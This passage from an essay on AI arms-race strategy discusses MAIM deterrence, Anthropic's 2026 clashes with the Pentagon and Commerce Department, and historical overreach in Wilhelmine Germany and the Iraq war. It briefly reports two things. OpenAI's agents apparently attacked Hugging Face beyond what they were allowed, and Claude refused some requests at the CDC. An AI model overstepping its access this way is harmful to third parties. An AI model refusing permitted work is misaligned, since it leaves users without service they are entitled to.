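For a state that wants only to survive, *V* is 1, and any danger is enough to make mutual restraint the best outcome. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore follows from their assumption about what states want. The assumption fits the usual public argument for racing, that China must not get there first. It fits less well with Trump's wish for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. A president who wants that, and whose advisers tell him the risks are small, may be playing a prisoner's dilemma even if his rival is not, and the rival cannot be sure whether he is.

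### When defence looks like attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that how hard a rivalry is to calm depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. If it is, a small lead may be enough to win a war, and each side must react quickly to whatever the other builds. If defence is easier, both sides can arm themselves without putting each other in much danger.

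Jervis's other condition is whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself and show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons. The security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and the two kinds of weapon look alike.

If superintelligence gives the military advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume, nobody without it could defend against a state that had it. Today's AI is more balanced between attack and defence, since a model such as Mythos can help people repair flaws in software as well as exploit them.

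Katzke and Futerman use a test related to Jervis's test for telling weapons apart. It comes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask whether a technology's military uses are distinguishable from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the economy and the armed forces. AI in general has military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and it is deeply built into both sectors, so a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to distinguish, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, and less deeply built in, because no economy would depend on it before it existed.

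The claim that rivals could detect a bid for superintelligence was easier to believe in 2024. The companies most likely to build superintelligence now run large commercial businesses and already use their models for part of their research. To outsiders, a training run for a better coding agent could look like a step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also concede that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or learned to train with less computing power.

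Even perfect inspection would not satisfy Jervis's condition. It could show that a state was building superintelligence, but not whether the state wanted protection or conquest, and the same system could serve either purpose. This is an argument for agreeing not to build superintelligence at all, since inspectors would then not have to judge anyone's motives.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

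Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI. They start from the same fear of a rival's success but think that fear could keep the peace. They call their idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state that makes a bid for superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to stop it, because it could lose control and endanger every state, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues think the rivals also have the means to stop it. A rival could secretly degrade a training run, hack the data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it. A state that expects this response has little to gain from making the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close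 to this situation, whether or not they have chosen it.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage a state might gain from AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck another country's power grid and communications but would still have to fear its nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them. AI might make this possible by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mainly meant to prevent a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues still want states to compete in using AI, and to cooperate in keeping dangerous models and chips away from terrorists.

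Sabotage can deter a state only if a rival detects the project in time, decides to act and succeeds. Suppose it has a 70% chance of detection, a 60% chance of deciding to act once it knows and a 50% chance of success if it tries. It would then stop only 21% of bids, and a determined state might well accept those odds. (These numbers are invented too.)

Detection is difficult because a breakthrough may not require new construction. A developer could find a better training method and use it in an existing data centre. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service could easily miss what was happening inside the company. Defenders of MAIM can reply that such a project would employ many people and depend on systems that leak information. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to make their data centres more transparent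 to each other. This would help, but a state planning a secret bid would have a strong reason to refuse.

States must also agree, at least roughly, on what would provoke sabotage. Other countries can observe a nuclear test, but nothing so clear marks the start of a bid for superintelligence. Claude already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. If rivals treated that as a bid for dominance, they would be sabotaging an ordinary, if ambitious, company, but if they waited for full recursive self-improvement, they might have only weeks to act. Vague threats can deter too, since a state that doesn't know what would provoke sabotage may be more cautious. But two states with different ideas of what counts as provocation could start a war while each believes it is acting defensively.

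To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce in advance how their responses would become more severe, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both measures would help if the attacker's identity and purpose were clear. But in July, Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI's agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward. If runaway agents from an American company broke into a Chinese data centre during a tense period, Beijing might mistake the attack for sabotage and respond in kind.

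Supporters can reply that the danger exists whether or not anyone names it, so states should prepare for it. That is a good reason to set up hotlines and choose data centre sites carefully. It is a weaker reason to rely on sabotage for safety, because the threat of sabotage also encourages states to hide and disperse their projects. Hidden projects are harder for rivals to sabotage and for outside evaluators to check.

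### If winning would not bring domination

Both arguments so far assume that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive advantage. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing without that assumption in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They agree that a race would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and would make technical safety research less likely to succeed. They also question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, winning would be worth less than advocates of racing suppose. They think states could get most of the benefits at much lower risk through cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

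Together with *The Manhattan Trap*, this poses a dilemma for advocates of racing. The larger the prize, the more reason rivals have to prevent anyone from winning it, but a small prize isn't worth the risk. The case for racing is strongest for an intermediate advantage, such as subnuclear dominance. This would be valuable to the winner, and rivals that kept their nuclear weapons would be less desperate to prevent it. Neither work rules this case out, and it may be what many officials in Washington mean when they talk about winning.

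The strongest reply from those who favour racing is that mutual restraint may not be achievable, because China might refuse to sign an agreement, or sign one and cheat. The fair comparison would then be between an American lead and a Chinese one. In terms of the trust dilemma, they are arguing that *p* is below the threshold. Anthropic adds that China will be more willing to cooperate if it is far behind, which would make a lead useful even to someone who wants an agreement.

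This is a strong argument for not falling behind. It is a weaker argument for seeking decisive superiority, because that would give China its strongest reason to cheat. Chinese officials can make the same argument, since they have no guarantee that the United States would stop. If both governments accept it, both race, and each can cite the other's racing as proof that it was right. Cooperation therefore depends on each government being able to verify what the other is doing.

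### The Pentagon's ultimatum

A company that seeks the lead must also deal with a government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

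In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes his example: the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

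On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either cut it off from the government and its contractors as a supply chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening.

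Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. But each makes sense for a different kind of supplier, because a government can exclude one it can replace but has to compel one it can't. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If Claude had been far ahead of every other model, he would have had more reason to compel Anthropic. A larger lead might therefore have given Anthropic more bargaining power but less freedom to walk away.

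### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The courts reached opposite results:

| Measure | What it did | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, and a designation under defence procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from federal agencies and from all business with military contractors | Ruled unlawful in California on 27 August |
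| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Excludes Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts | Upheld in Washington on 25 September, and still in force |

The California court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures Anthropic challenged. In it, the government mainly argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery, but it later accepted that the company had no access to models on the government's secure systems. The court also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the ban and said a deal was "very close".

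The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in an active military conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In September it ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question under this law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to work during an operation, even if Anthropic meant well.

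The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that the procurement law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The court held that the other law has no such requirement, though the dissenting judge thought it does. The courts also read the same evidence differently. Claude had once refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court counted this as support for the Pentagon's fear, while the California court pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had quickly worked to fix the problem.

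On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three earlier rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

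Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, according to the Romanian news report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul, 2026). It could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth's original order was a much greater threat because it put at risk Anthropic's access to the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all work for the military. Anthropic cannot run its models without those data centres.

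### The ban on foreign users

The second clash was over a model's safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic shut both models down for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality. The order was the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

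Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use them for harm. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said the government had not explained its concerns in detail. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations, many of which run critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them.

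In February the government objected that Anthropic placed too many limits on its model, and in June it objected that the limits were too weak. The two objections concerned different users, so they don't contradict each other. Together they show how little a leading company can decide for itself. Anthropic could not decide alone what the military could do with Claude, or whether a customer in London could use it.

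IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports warnings from investors that the freeze gave Chinese rivals time to catch up. The freeze lasted two and a half weeks, a small part of a lead of about seven months, and Anthropic's staff in America could presumably continue most of their research. The loss of trust may matter more, because the order took effect without warning and treated users in allied countries the same as users in China. Allied governments now have a good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, since nobody in Washington can switch it off. Doing so would be a mild form of balancing, and it would weaken the coalition of democracies that Amodei wants to lead.

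### Will a state tolerate a private rival?

Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes *Stratechery*, commented on the Pentagon dispute soon after the February orders. He takes literally Amodei's earlier remark that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Law depends on someone with the power to enforce it, Thompson says, and nuclear weapons limit what even the United States can do to a country that has them. If AI is becoming that powerful, he argues, Anthropic is building a base of power that could one day rival the American military, while claiming a right to decide how the military may use the company's AI.

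Thompson argues that no state would let a private company keep the final say over technology that could rival its military. In his view, either Anthropic leaves the final decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he accepts that current models do not rival the military, but he bases his argument on where Amodei himself says the technology is going. Opponents of the company have begun to use its warnings in the same way. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank close to Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the threats from frontier models in support of the Pentagon.

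Thompson also makes a democratic argument, which is easier to accept. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute makes a similar but narrower point. Its lawyer Joel Thayer grants that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

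Events in 2026 support only part of Thompson's prediction. The government did act harshly when Anthropic refused it, but the California court found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, and nothing in its account suggests that they feared a rival power. The government also carried out only Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off, not his threat to force it to supply Claude, and by August it was discussing work with the company on Mythos. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's main demand and is still in business, with Amodei in charge. But it was one of several suppliers, and the government might be less patient with a company that had no equal.

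A more basic problem with Thompson's reasoning is that it also applies to the state. If AI is powerful enough to make a private company that controls it intolerable, it is powerful enough to make a government that controls it dangerous to its own citizens. *The Manhattan Trap* counts this among the dangers of winning the race. The danger is greatest in the uses that Anthropic refused to allow. Surveillance of a whole population used to require many officials, and armies needed soldiers, who could refuse an illegal order. AI could remove both obstacles, so allowing "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does.

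Thompson partly agrees. He is uneasy about surveillance and wants new laws and stronger oversight, but doesn't want company executives to make the rules. He is right that a company's contract is a poor substitute for law, because Anthropic could change its terms, and the Pentagon found another supplier the day it expelled Anthropic. But his answer also depends on a legislature that acts and courts that can overrule the executive branch on matters of security. One court did so in August, but the other largely deferred to the Pentagon, so citizens would be unwise to depend on judges alone.

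### Why a company is in a different position from a state

A company can trigger a security dilemma much as a state can. Its rivals can see what it could do with a lead but not what it intends, and they are little reassured when it says it is more responsible than they are. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over such doubts, and Anthropic now gives others a reason to hurry. A developer that talks about dominance, or about how dangerous its technology is, should expect other companies and governments to believe it.

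The arguments about war do not apply to companies in the same way. OpenAI cannot use military force against Anthropic's data centres, and it would face prosecution if it sabotaged them. Companies also answer to a government that can solve the problem of trust. Two American companies could both hold back if a law required it and inspectors enforced it, even if they distrusted each other completely, whereas two states in a trust dilemma must judge for themselves whether the other will hold back. An executive's claim that no company can slow down alone therefore supports regulation, and is only a weak argument for racing.

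A company's plans are also less reliable because a government can overrule them. A state that wins a lead can decide how to use it, but a company can lose that choice to an order from the Pentagon or the Commerce Department, and such orders become more likely as its models become more important. Anthropic's case for leading rests on what it would do with a lead, but whoever is president at the time may decide that instead. The courts offer some protection, though it can be slow and incomplete. The California judge made a preliminary ruling for Anthropic within a month of the February orders, as the Washington Examiner reports, but her final judgment took six months, about as long as the leads that companies hope to use for safety. The court in Washington left the other designation in force throughout.

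A company that draws closer to its government to avoid this treatment also acquires that government's enemies. Foreign states have more reason to attack a company whose models plan military operations than one that sells coding tools. If the United States relied on a single developer for a decisive advantage, that developer's data centres would be among the first targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

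## What do Germany before 1914 and the Iraq war of 2003 show about overreach?

Governments have often tried to make their countries safe by becoming stronger than everyone else. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge Britain, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove a threat before it could grow. Both states were powerful and acted partly out of fear, and both took on burdens that outweighed their gains. Historians and political scientists disagree about what went wrong, and about whether such failures are typical.

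### Why powerful states overreach

The American political scientist Stephen Walt argues in *The origins of alliances* (1987) that states ally against threats and not simply against power. How threatening a state looks depends on its strength, how close it is, whether its forces are suited to attack, and what others think it wants. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), Walt uses this "balance of threat" to explain why most medium-sized powers valued the United States as an ally during the Cold War, even though it was the stronger superpower. The Soviet Union worried them more because it was next door to many of them, had a large army built for conquest and openly wanted to spread communism. If Walt is right, a state that becomes more aggressive should meet more resistance even when its power has not changed.

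In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder, also a political scientist, traces overreach to domestic politics. He argues that groups such as industries and branches of the armed forces each profit from one part of an expansionist policy, so they back each other's demands and tell the public that the whole package is necessary for national survival. They claim that each conquest makes further conquests easier and each loss leads to more losses, that attack is easier than defence, and that threats make other states give way. In time the public and even the leaders come to believe these claims, which Snyder calls "myths of empire". If this explanation is right, we would expect governments to continue with a policy long after it has made them less safe, and to defend it with contradictory arguments.

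The historian Paul Kennedy gives an economic explanation of overreach in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). A great power has to divide its wealth between defence, consumption and investment. If it takes on more commitments than its economy can support, investment suffers and faster-growing rivals overtake it. Kennedy calls this *imperial overstretch*. The signs would be military costs that squeeze out investment and more obligations than the state can defend at once. This could happen to a state with sensible leaders and no coalition against it.

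Kennedy's book became famous as a warning to the United States, but the Soviet Union collapsed first. He admitted in the *New Statesman* (2023) that the book might have missed its moment if it had appeared three years later. *Was Paul Kennedy Right?* (Porter, 2015) defends him. Kennedy had forecast that the United States would decline slowly relative to other countries, and had written that Soviet problems were probably much worse than American ones. The defence is fair, although a forecast of gradual decline over several decades is hard to prove wrong.

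### Bismarck stops expanding

Otto von Bismarck united Germany through three wars between 1864 and 1871, and then fought no more wars in Europe. The new empire was the strongest land power in Europe, but it lay between France and Russia, and a coalition of its neighbours could still have defeated it. Bismarck assured them that Germany wanted no more territory in Europe. He made alliances with Austria-Hungary in 1879 and Italy in 1882, signed a secret neutrality treaty with Russia in 1887, and kept the navy too small to worry Britain. France wanted revenge for the loss of Alsace and Lorraine but had no major ally.

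Bismarck's generals sometimes urged him to attack a rival before it grew stronger. *Imperial Temptations* (Snyder, 2003) recounts his answer that preventive war is like committing suicide from fear of death. He expected an unprovoked attack to bring other states in on the victim's side. His restraint had limits, since he had taken the two French provinces and made France a lasting enemy. He also made treaty promises to Austria-Hungary and Russia that would have been hard to keep if the two had fought.

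Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in 1890 and let Germany's treaty with Russia lapse. By 1894 France and Russia were allies, so Germany had a hostile coalition on both sides four years before it started building a battle fleet. The fleet therefore cannot have caused that alliance.

### A fleet that depended on Britain's other enemies

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of the German navy office in 1897. He wanted Germany to have colonies and overseas trade that did not depend on British goodwill. The Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Britain would still have had more, but Tirpitz thought that two German battleships for every three British ones would be enough to make Britain avoid a fight.

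Tirpitz called this the "risk theory". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Britain has 30 battleships, Germany has 20, and France and Russia have 20 between them. Britain could defeat Germany, but if it lost 15 ships doing so, its remaining 15 would face 20 French and Russian ones. Under the theory, a prudent British government would therefore avoid war with Germany and make concessions instead.

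The calculation worked only if France and Russia were Britain's enemies. If Britain settled its quarrels with them, 15 surviving ships would be plenty, and the German fleet would no longer deter Britain. The larger the German fleet grew, the more reason Britain had to seek that settlement.

Britain allied with Japan in 1902, which let it bring ships home from Asia. In 1904 it reached an *entente*, or understanding, with France over their colonial disputes. Germany tried to break up the entente in 1905 by starting a crisis over Morocco, expecting to show France that Britain would not stand by it. Britain supported France, and the two grew closer. In 1907 Britain reached a similar understanding with Russia, whose navy Japan had largely destroyed two years earlier. Neither entente obliged Britain to fight, but by then the risk theory had largely failed.

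### HMS Dreadnought and the race in numbers

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns and turbine engines. It was so much faster and more powerful than earlier battleships that it made them all second-rate, including Britain's own. Britain had many more of these older ships than Germany, so it gave up part of its advantage, and Germany could compete in the new type almost from the beginning. The Royal Navy answered critics by saying that other navies were planning similar ships and that it was better to be first.

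Germany then passed a law in 1908 that raised its building pace to four large ships a year. Many people in Britain feared that Germany would secretly build faster still, and in 1909 the British government agreed to order eight dreadnoughts instead of four. The spending figures below come from the historian A. J. P. Taylor's *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe*. The ship counts include battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but had thinner armour.

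| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Naval spending, 1900 | £29 million | £7 million |
| Naval spending, 1910 | £40 million | £21 million |
| Naval spending, 1914 | £47 million | £22 million |
| Dreadnoughts in service, end of 1910 | 10 | 5 |
| Dreadnoughts in service, August 1914 | 29 | 17 |

Germany cut Britain's advantage in naval spending from 4:1 to 2:1 in ten years, but got no further. When war came, it had 59% as many dreadnoughts as Britain, close to Tirpitz's target of two thirds but short of it. Britain could put its navy first because it was an island, while Germany also had to pay for one of the largest armies in Europe. By Taylor's figures, Germany spent £88 million on its army in 1914, about three times as much as Britain.

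Britain and Germany tried several times to negotiate. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss slower warship building and possible colonial concessions. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Britain refused because it feared that Germany could then defeat France, and Germany went ahead with a new navy law. Britain moved battleships from the Mediterranean to home waters, while France concentrated its own fleet in the Mediterranean. The race then eased. In 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, and the German government was giving new money mainly to the army.

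### Was Germany less secure in 1914?

In 1887 Germany had treaties with three great powers, and France was alone. By 1914 Germany faced an alliance of France and Russia, with Britain likely to join them, and Austria-Hungary was the only great power it could rely on. Italy stayed neutral when war began and later joined the other side. German generals feared that within a few years Russia's army would be too strong to defeat, which made some of them prefer war sooner.

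Germany's fleet did not keep Britain out of the war. Britain blockaded Germany from a distance, and the German battleships spent most of the war in port. In 1917 Germany tried to break the blockade with unrestricted submarine attacks, which brought the United States into the war against it.

Walt's explanation fits Britain's change of policy fairly well, because the German fleet was close to Britain and had little purpose except to threaten it. But the ententes also solved problems unrelated to Germany, such as French claims in Africa and Russian pressure towards India. The Boer War, which ended in 1902, had shown Britain the disadvantages of having no allies. The naval race did not cause the First World War by itself. The war grew out of a crisis in the Balkans after the race had begun to ease, and Britain's immediate reason for joining was Germany's invasion of Belgium.

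Kennedy's explanation fits Germany less well. Its economy was growing faster than Britain's, and by 1913 it was manufacturing more than Britain. Paying for the fleet was still a political problem. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, resigned in 1909 after parliament rejected a tax he wanted, but a different government might have raised the money.

Snyder's account best explains why Germany continued after 1907. Heavy industry wanted the fleet, landowners wanted tariffs on foreign grain, and the army wanted a plan for a rapid attack. The fleet alarmed Britain, the tariffs hurt Russia, and the army's plan required an invasion of France through Belgium. Each group got the policy it wanted, and nobody had to answer for the combined effect. Snyder adds that the directors of Krupp, which made steel for warships, subsidised the Navy League that campaigned for a larger fleet. German naval planners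 also contradicted themselves by arguing that Britain would use its naval superiority to strangle German trade, yet would not seriously resist Germany's attempt to close the gap.

### Acting before a threat is fully formed

After al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration decided it could no longer rely on deterrence. Terrorists who are willing to die do not fear retaliation, and a hostile state might give them chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The National Security Strategy of September 2002 therefore called for action against "emerging threats before they are fully formed" (quoted in Chazelle, 2003, *Bush's Desolate Imperium*).

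The administration called this pre-emption, which usually means striking an enemy who is about to attack. Many international lawyers accept that as self-defence. But the new doctrine also covered *preventive war*, which means attacking a state that may become dangerous years later, and most international lawyers reject that.

The strategy also sought *primacy*, a position so far ahead of other states that none could hope to compete. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said the aim was to dissuade any potential adversary from trying to equal or surpass American power. Some observers suspected that the doctrine was only a justification for a war the administration already wanted. Jervis, whose work on the security dilemma was discussed earlier, thought the doctrine was real. He pointed out that people tend to act on the reasons they have given, even if those reasons began as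 excuses. Snyder describes a similar process in earlier empires.

In November 2002 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and weapons inspectors returned. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The United States, Britain and Spain then proposed a second resolution to clear the way for war. France and Russia were ready to veto it and Germany opposed it, so the sponsors abandoned it on 17 March 2003 without a vote. The invasion began three days later. The United States and Britain said that earlier resolutions already authorised force, but many other governments disputed this.

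### The case for invading Iraq

Saddam Hussein had invaded two of his neighbours and had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds. He had obstructed UN inspectors for years, and even some governments that opposed the war suspected that he had banned weapons. President Bill Clinton had warned that Saddam would one day use such weapons. International support for sanctions was weakening, so the policy of containing Iraq might not have lasted. If Saddam had built a nuclear weapon, it would have been too late to remove him safely. Given what people knew at the time, a reasonable person could have thought that waiting was riskier than going to war.

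There was also a humanitarian case for the war, since Saddam's government had killed very large numbers of its own people. Stieb (2024), in *Orientalism, Liberal Empire, and the 2003 Iraq War*, finds that a liberal belief in universal values helped to justify the war. Ignatieff, in *American Empire*, called the planned invasion an "imperial operation" that would make the United States the guarantor of peace and democratisation across the region. Bush rejected that description, saying "We are not an imperial power" (quoted by the Cato Institute).

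Other critics doubted that the war was necessary. Hendrickson (2003), in *Preserving the Imbalance of Power*, thought deterrence could work against Saddam. Rice had thought so too, writing in 2000 that any Iraqi use of weapons of mass destruction would bring "national obliteration". Snyder noticed a contradiction in the administration's argument. The administration held that Saddam could not be deterred from using these weapons, yet Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld expected Iraqis to refuse orders to use them during an American invasion, when Saddam would have had the most reason to give such orders.

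In an essay written before the invasion, Snyder warned that preventive war could exhaust the United States even if no great power opposed it, because weaker opponents fighting on their own ground often care more about the outcome. He could not have chosen the case for its failure, so his warning deserves more weight than an explanation written afterwards.

### What the war cost

American and British forces took Baghdad in three weeks. The coalition then dissolved Iraq's army and barred many members of the ruling party from public jobs, and an insurgency grew into a civil war. Investigators found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

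In December 2002 the White House budget director estimated that a war with Iraq would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The Congressional Research Service later put the cost at about $815 billion up to 2014. Almost 4,500 American troops died, and Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of deaths, recorded well over 100,000 violent civilian deaths by the end of 2011. Estimates that include deaths from causes such as failing health care are several times higher, though researchers dispute them.

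Defenders of the war blame the failure on how the coalition ran the occupation. Violence fell sharply after Bush sent more troops in 2007 and Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda. On this view, the United States lost its gains by withdrawing in 2011, and the jihadist group Islamic State took much of northern Iraq three years later. Better planning would probably have saved many lives. But a strategy of preventive war has to cover what happens after the enemy's government falls, and planners who believe the myth that attack is easy have little reason to think about it.

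The war does not fit Kennedy's theory closely. It cost less than 1% of what the American economy produced in those years, and the United States remained the strongest military power. The war may have done more harm politically. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) counts Iraq among the costly crusades of a period when American leaders faced no powerful opponent and paid little attention to others' concerns. In an essay for CIRSD, he also argues that seeking dominance gives America's foreign policy elite power, status and plenty to do, although its members sincerely believe that dominance is good for the country. This resembles Snyder's account, except that the elite's self-interest is less deliberate.

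### Libya, Iran and North Korea

The Bush administration hoped the Iraq war would frighten other states into giving up their weapons programmes, so the war is a direct test of the claim that threats make others comply.

Libya is the best example the war's defenders have. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced he would give up his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. But he had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s, and American and British officials had been negotiating with him for months. In October 2003 they had also intercepted a ship carrying nuclear equipment to Libya. The invasion probably helped persuade him, though it is hard to say how much. In 2011 NATO air power helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea later cited Libya as a reason not to disarm.

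American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon in the autumn of 2003. Fear of an American attack may have been one reason, and the exposure of Iran's secret facilities was probably another. But Iran kept developing its ability to enrich uranium. The Iraq war also removed Iran's worst enemy, Saddam Hussein, and parties friendly to Iran gained power in Baghdad.

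North Korea did the opposite of what the administration wanted. It unsealed a nuclear reactor in December 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Snyder thinks it acted mainly because it feared the new doctrine and because Bush was reluctant to negotiate. He may overstate this, since North Korea had worked on nuclear weapons long before Bush took office. Still, the United States did not attack North Korea, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. A government comparing North Korea with Iraq had good reason to think being able to retaliate was safer than being weak.

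### Why so few states resisted American power

France and Germany led the opposition to the Iraq war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory. Walt calls this "soft balancing", obstructing a powerful state through diplomacy without building up arms or forming an alliance against it. America's allies went no further, and seven more countries joined NATO in March 2004. The Star's *Acting together* (2026) puts the eventual number of American allies at about 70.

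Before the Iraq war, Walt (2000) argued in *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"* that America seemed less threatening than its power suggested, and that each country preferred to leave the burden of opposing it to others. He advised Washington to restrain itself so that both would remain true.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the lack of resistance differently. In work published from 1999 onwards, they argued that the United States was too far ahead for other states to balance against it. A rival would have needed decades of heavy spending, and that would have alarmed its neighbours long before it alarmed Washington. A coalition would have been no easier to form, because its members distrusted each other. Brooks and Wohlforth still recommended restraint, but on their account a large enough lead protects a state from balancing even if it behaves badly.

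The Iraq war fits their theory well, because the United States started a war that much of the world opposed, and no great power went to war against the United States in response. Walt can reply that America's allies had no reason to think they might be attacked next.

Events in 2026 offer a better test, because the United States now threatens allies too. President Trump has claimed Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and has talked of making Canada a state. In January Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced a new partnership with China and urged medium-sized powers to work together. American power had hardly changed in a year but American behaviour had, which favours Walt's explanation. The evidence is still thin. Walt concedes that America's closest allies were slow to push back, and by February the worst of the Greenland crisis seemed to have passed, according to Tabatabai and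 Drennan (2026) in *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy*.

### The case for hegemony

Some scholars think that seeking superiority is a state's best hope of safety. John Mearsheimer sets out this theory, *offensive realism*, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). No world government protects states, they can all harm each other, and none can be certain what the others intend. A state that settles for just enough power may later find that it misjudged a rival. The safest position is therefore that of a *hegemon*, a state so strong that no other could seriously fight it. Mearsheimer thinks oceans make it practically impossible to dominate the whole world, so the realistic goal is to dominate one's own region, as the United States does.

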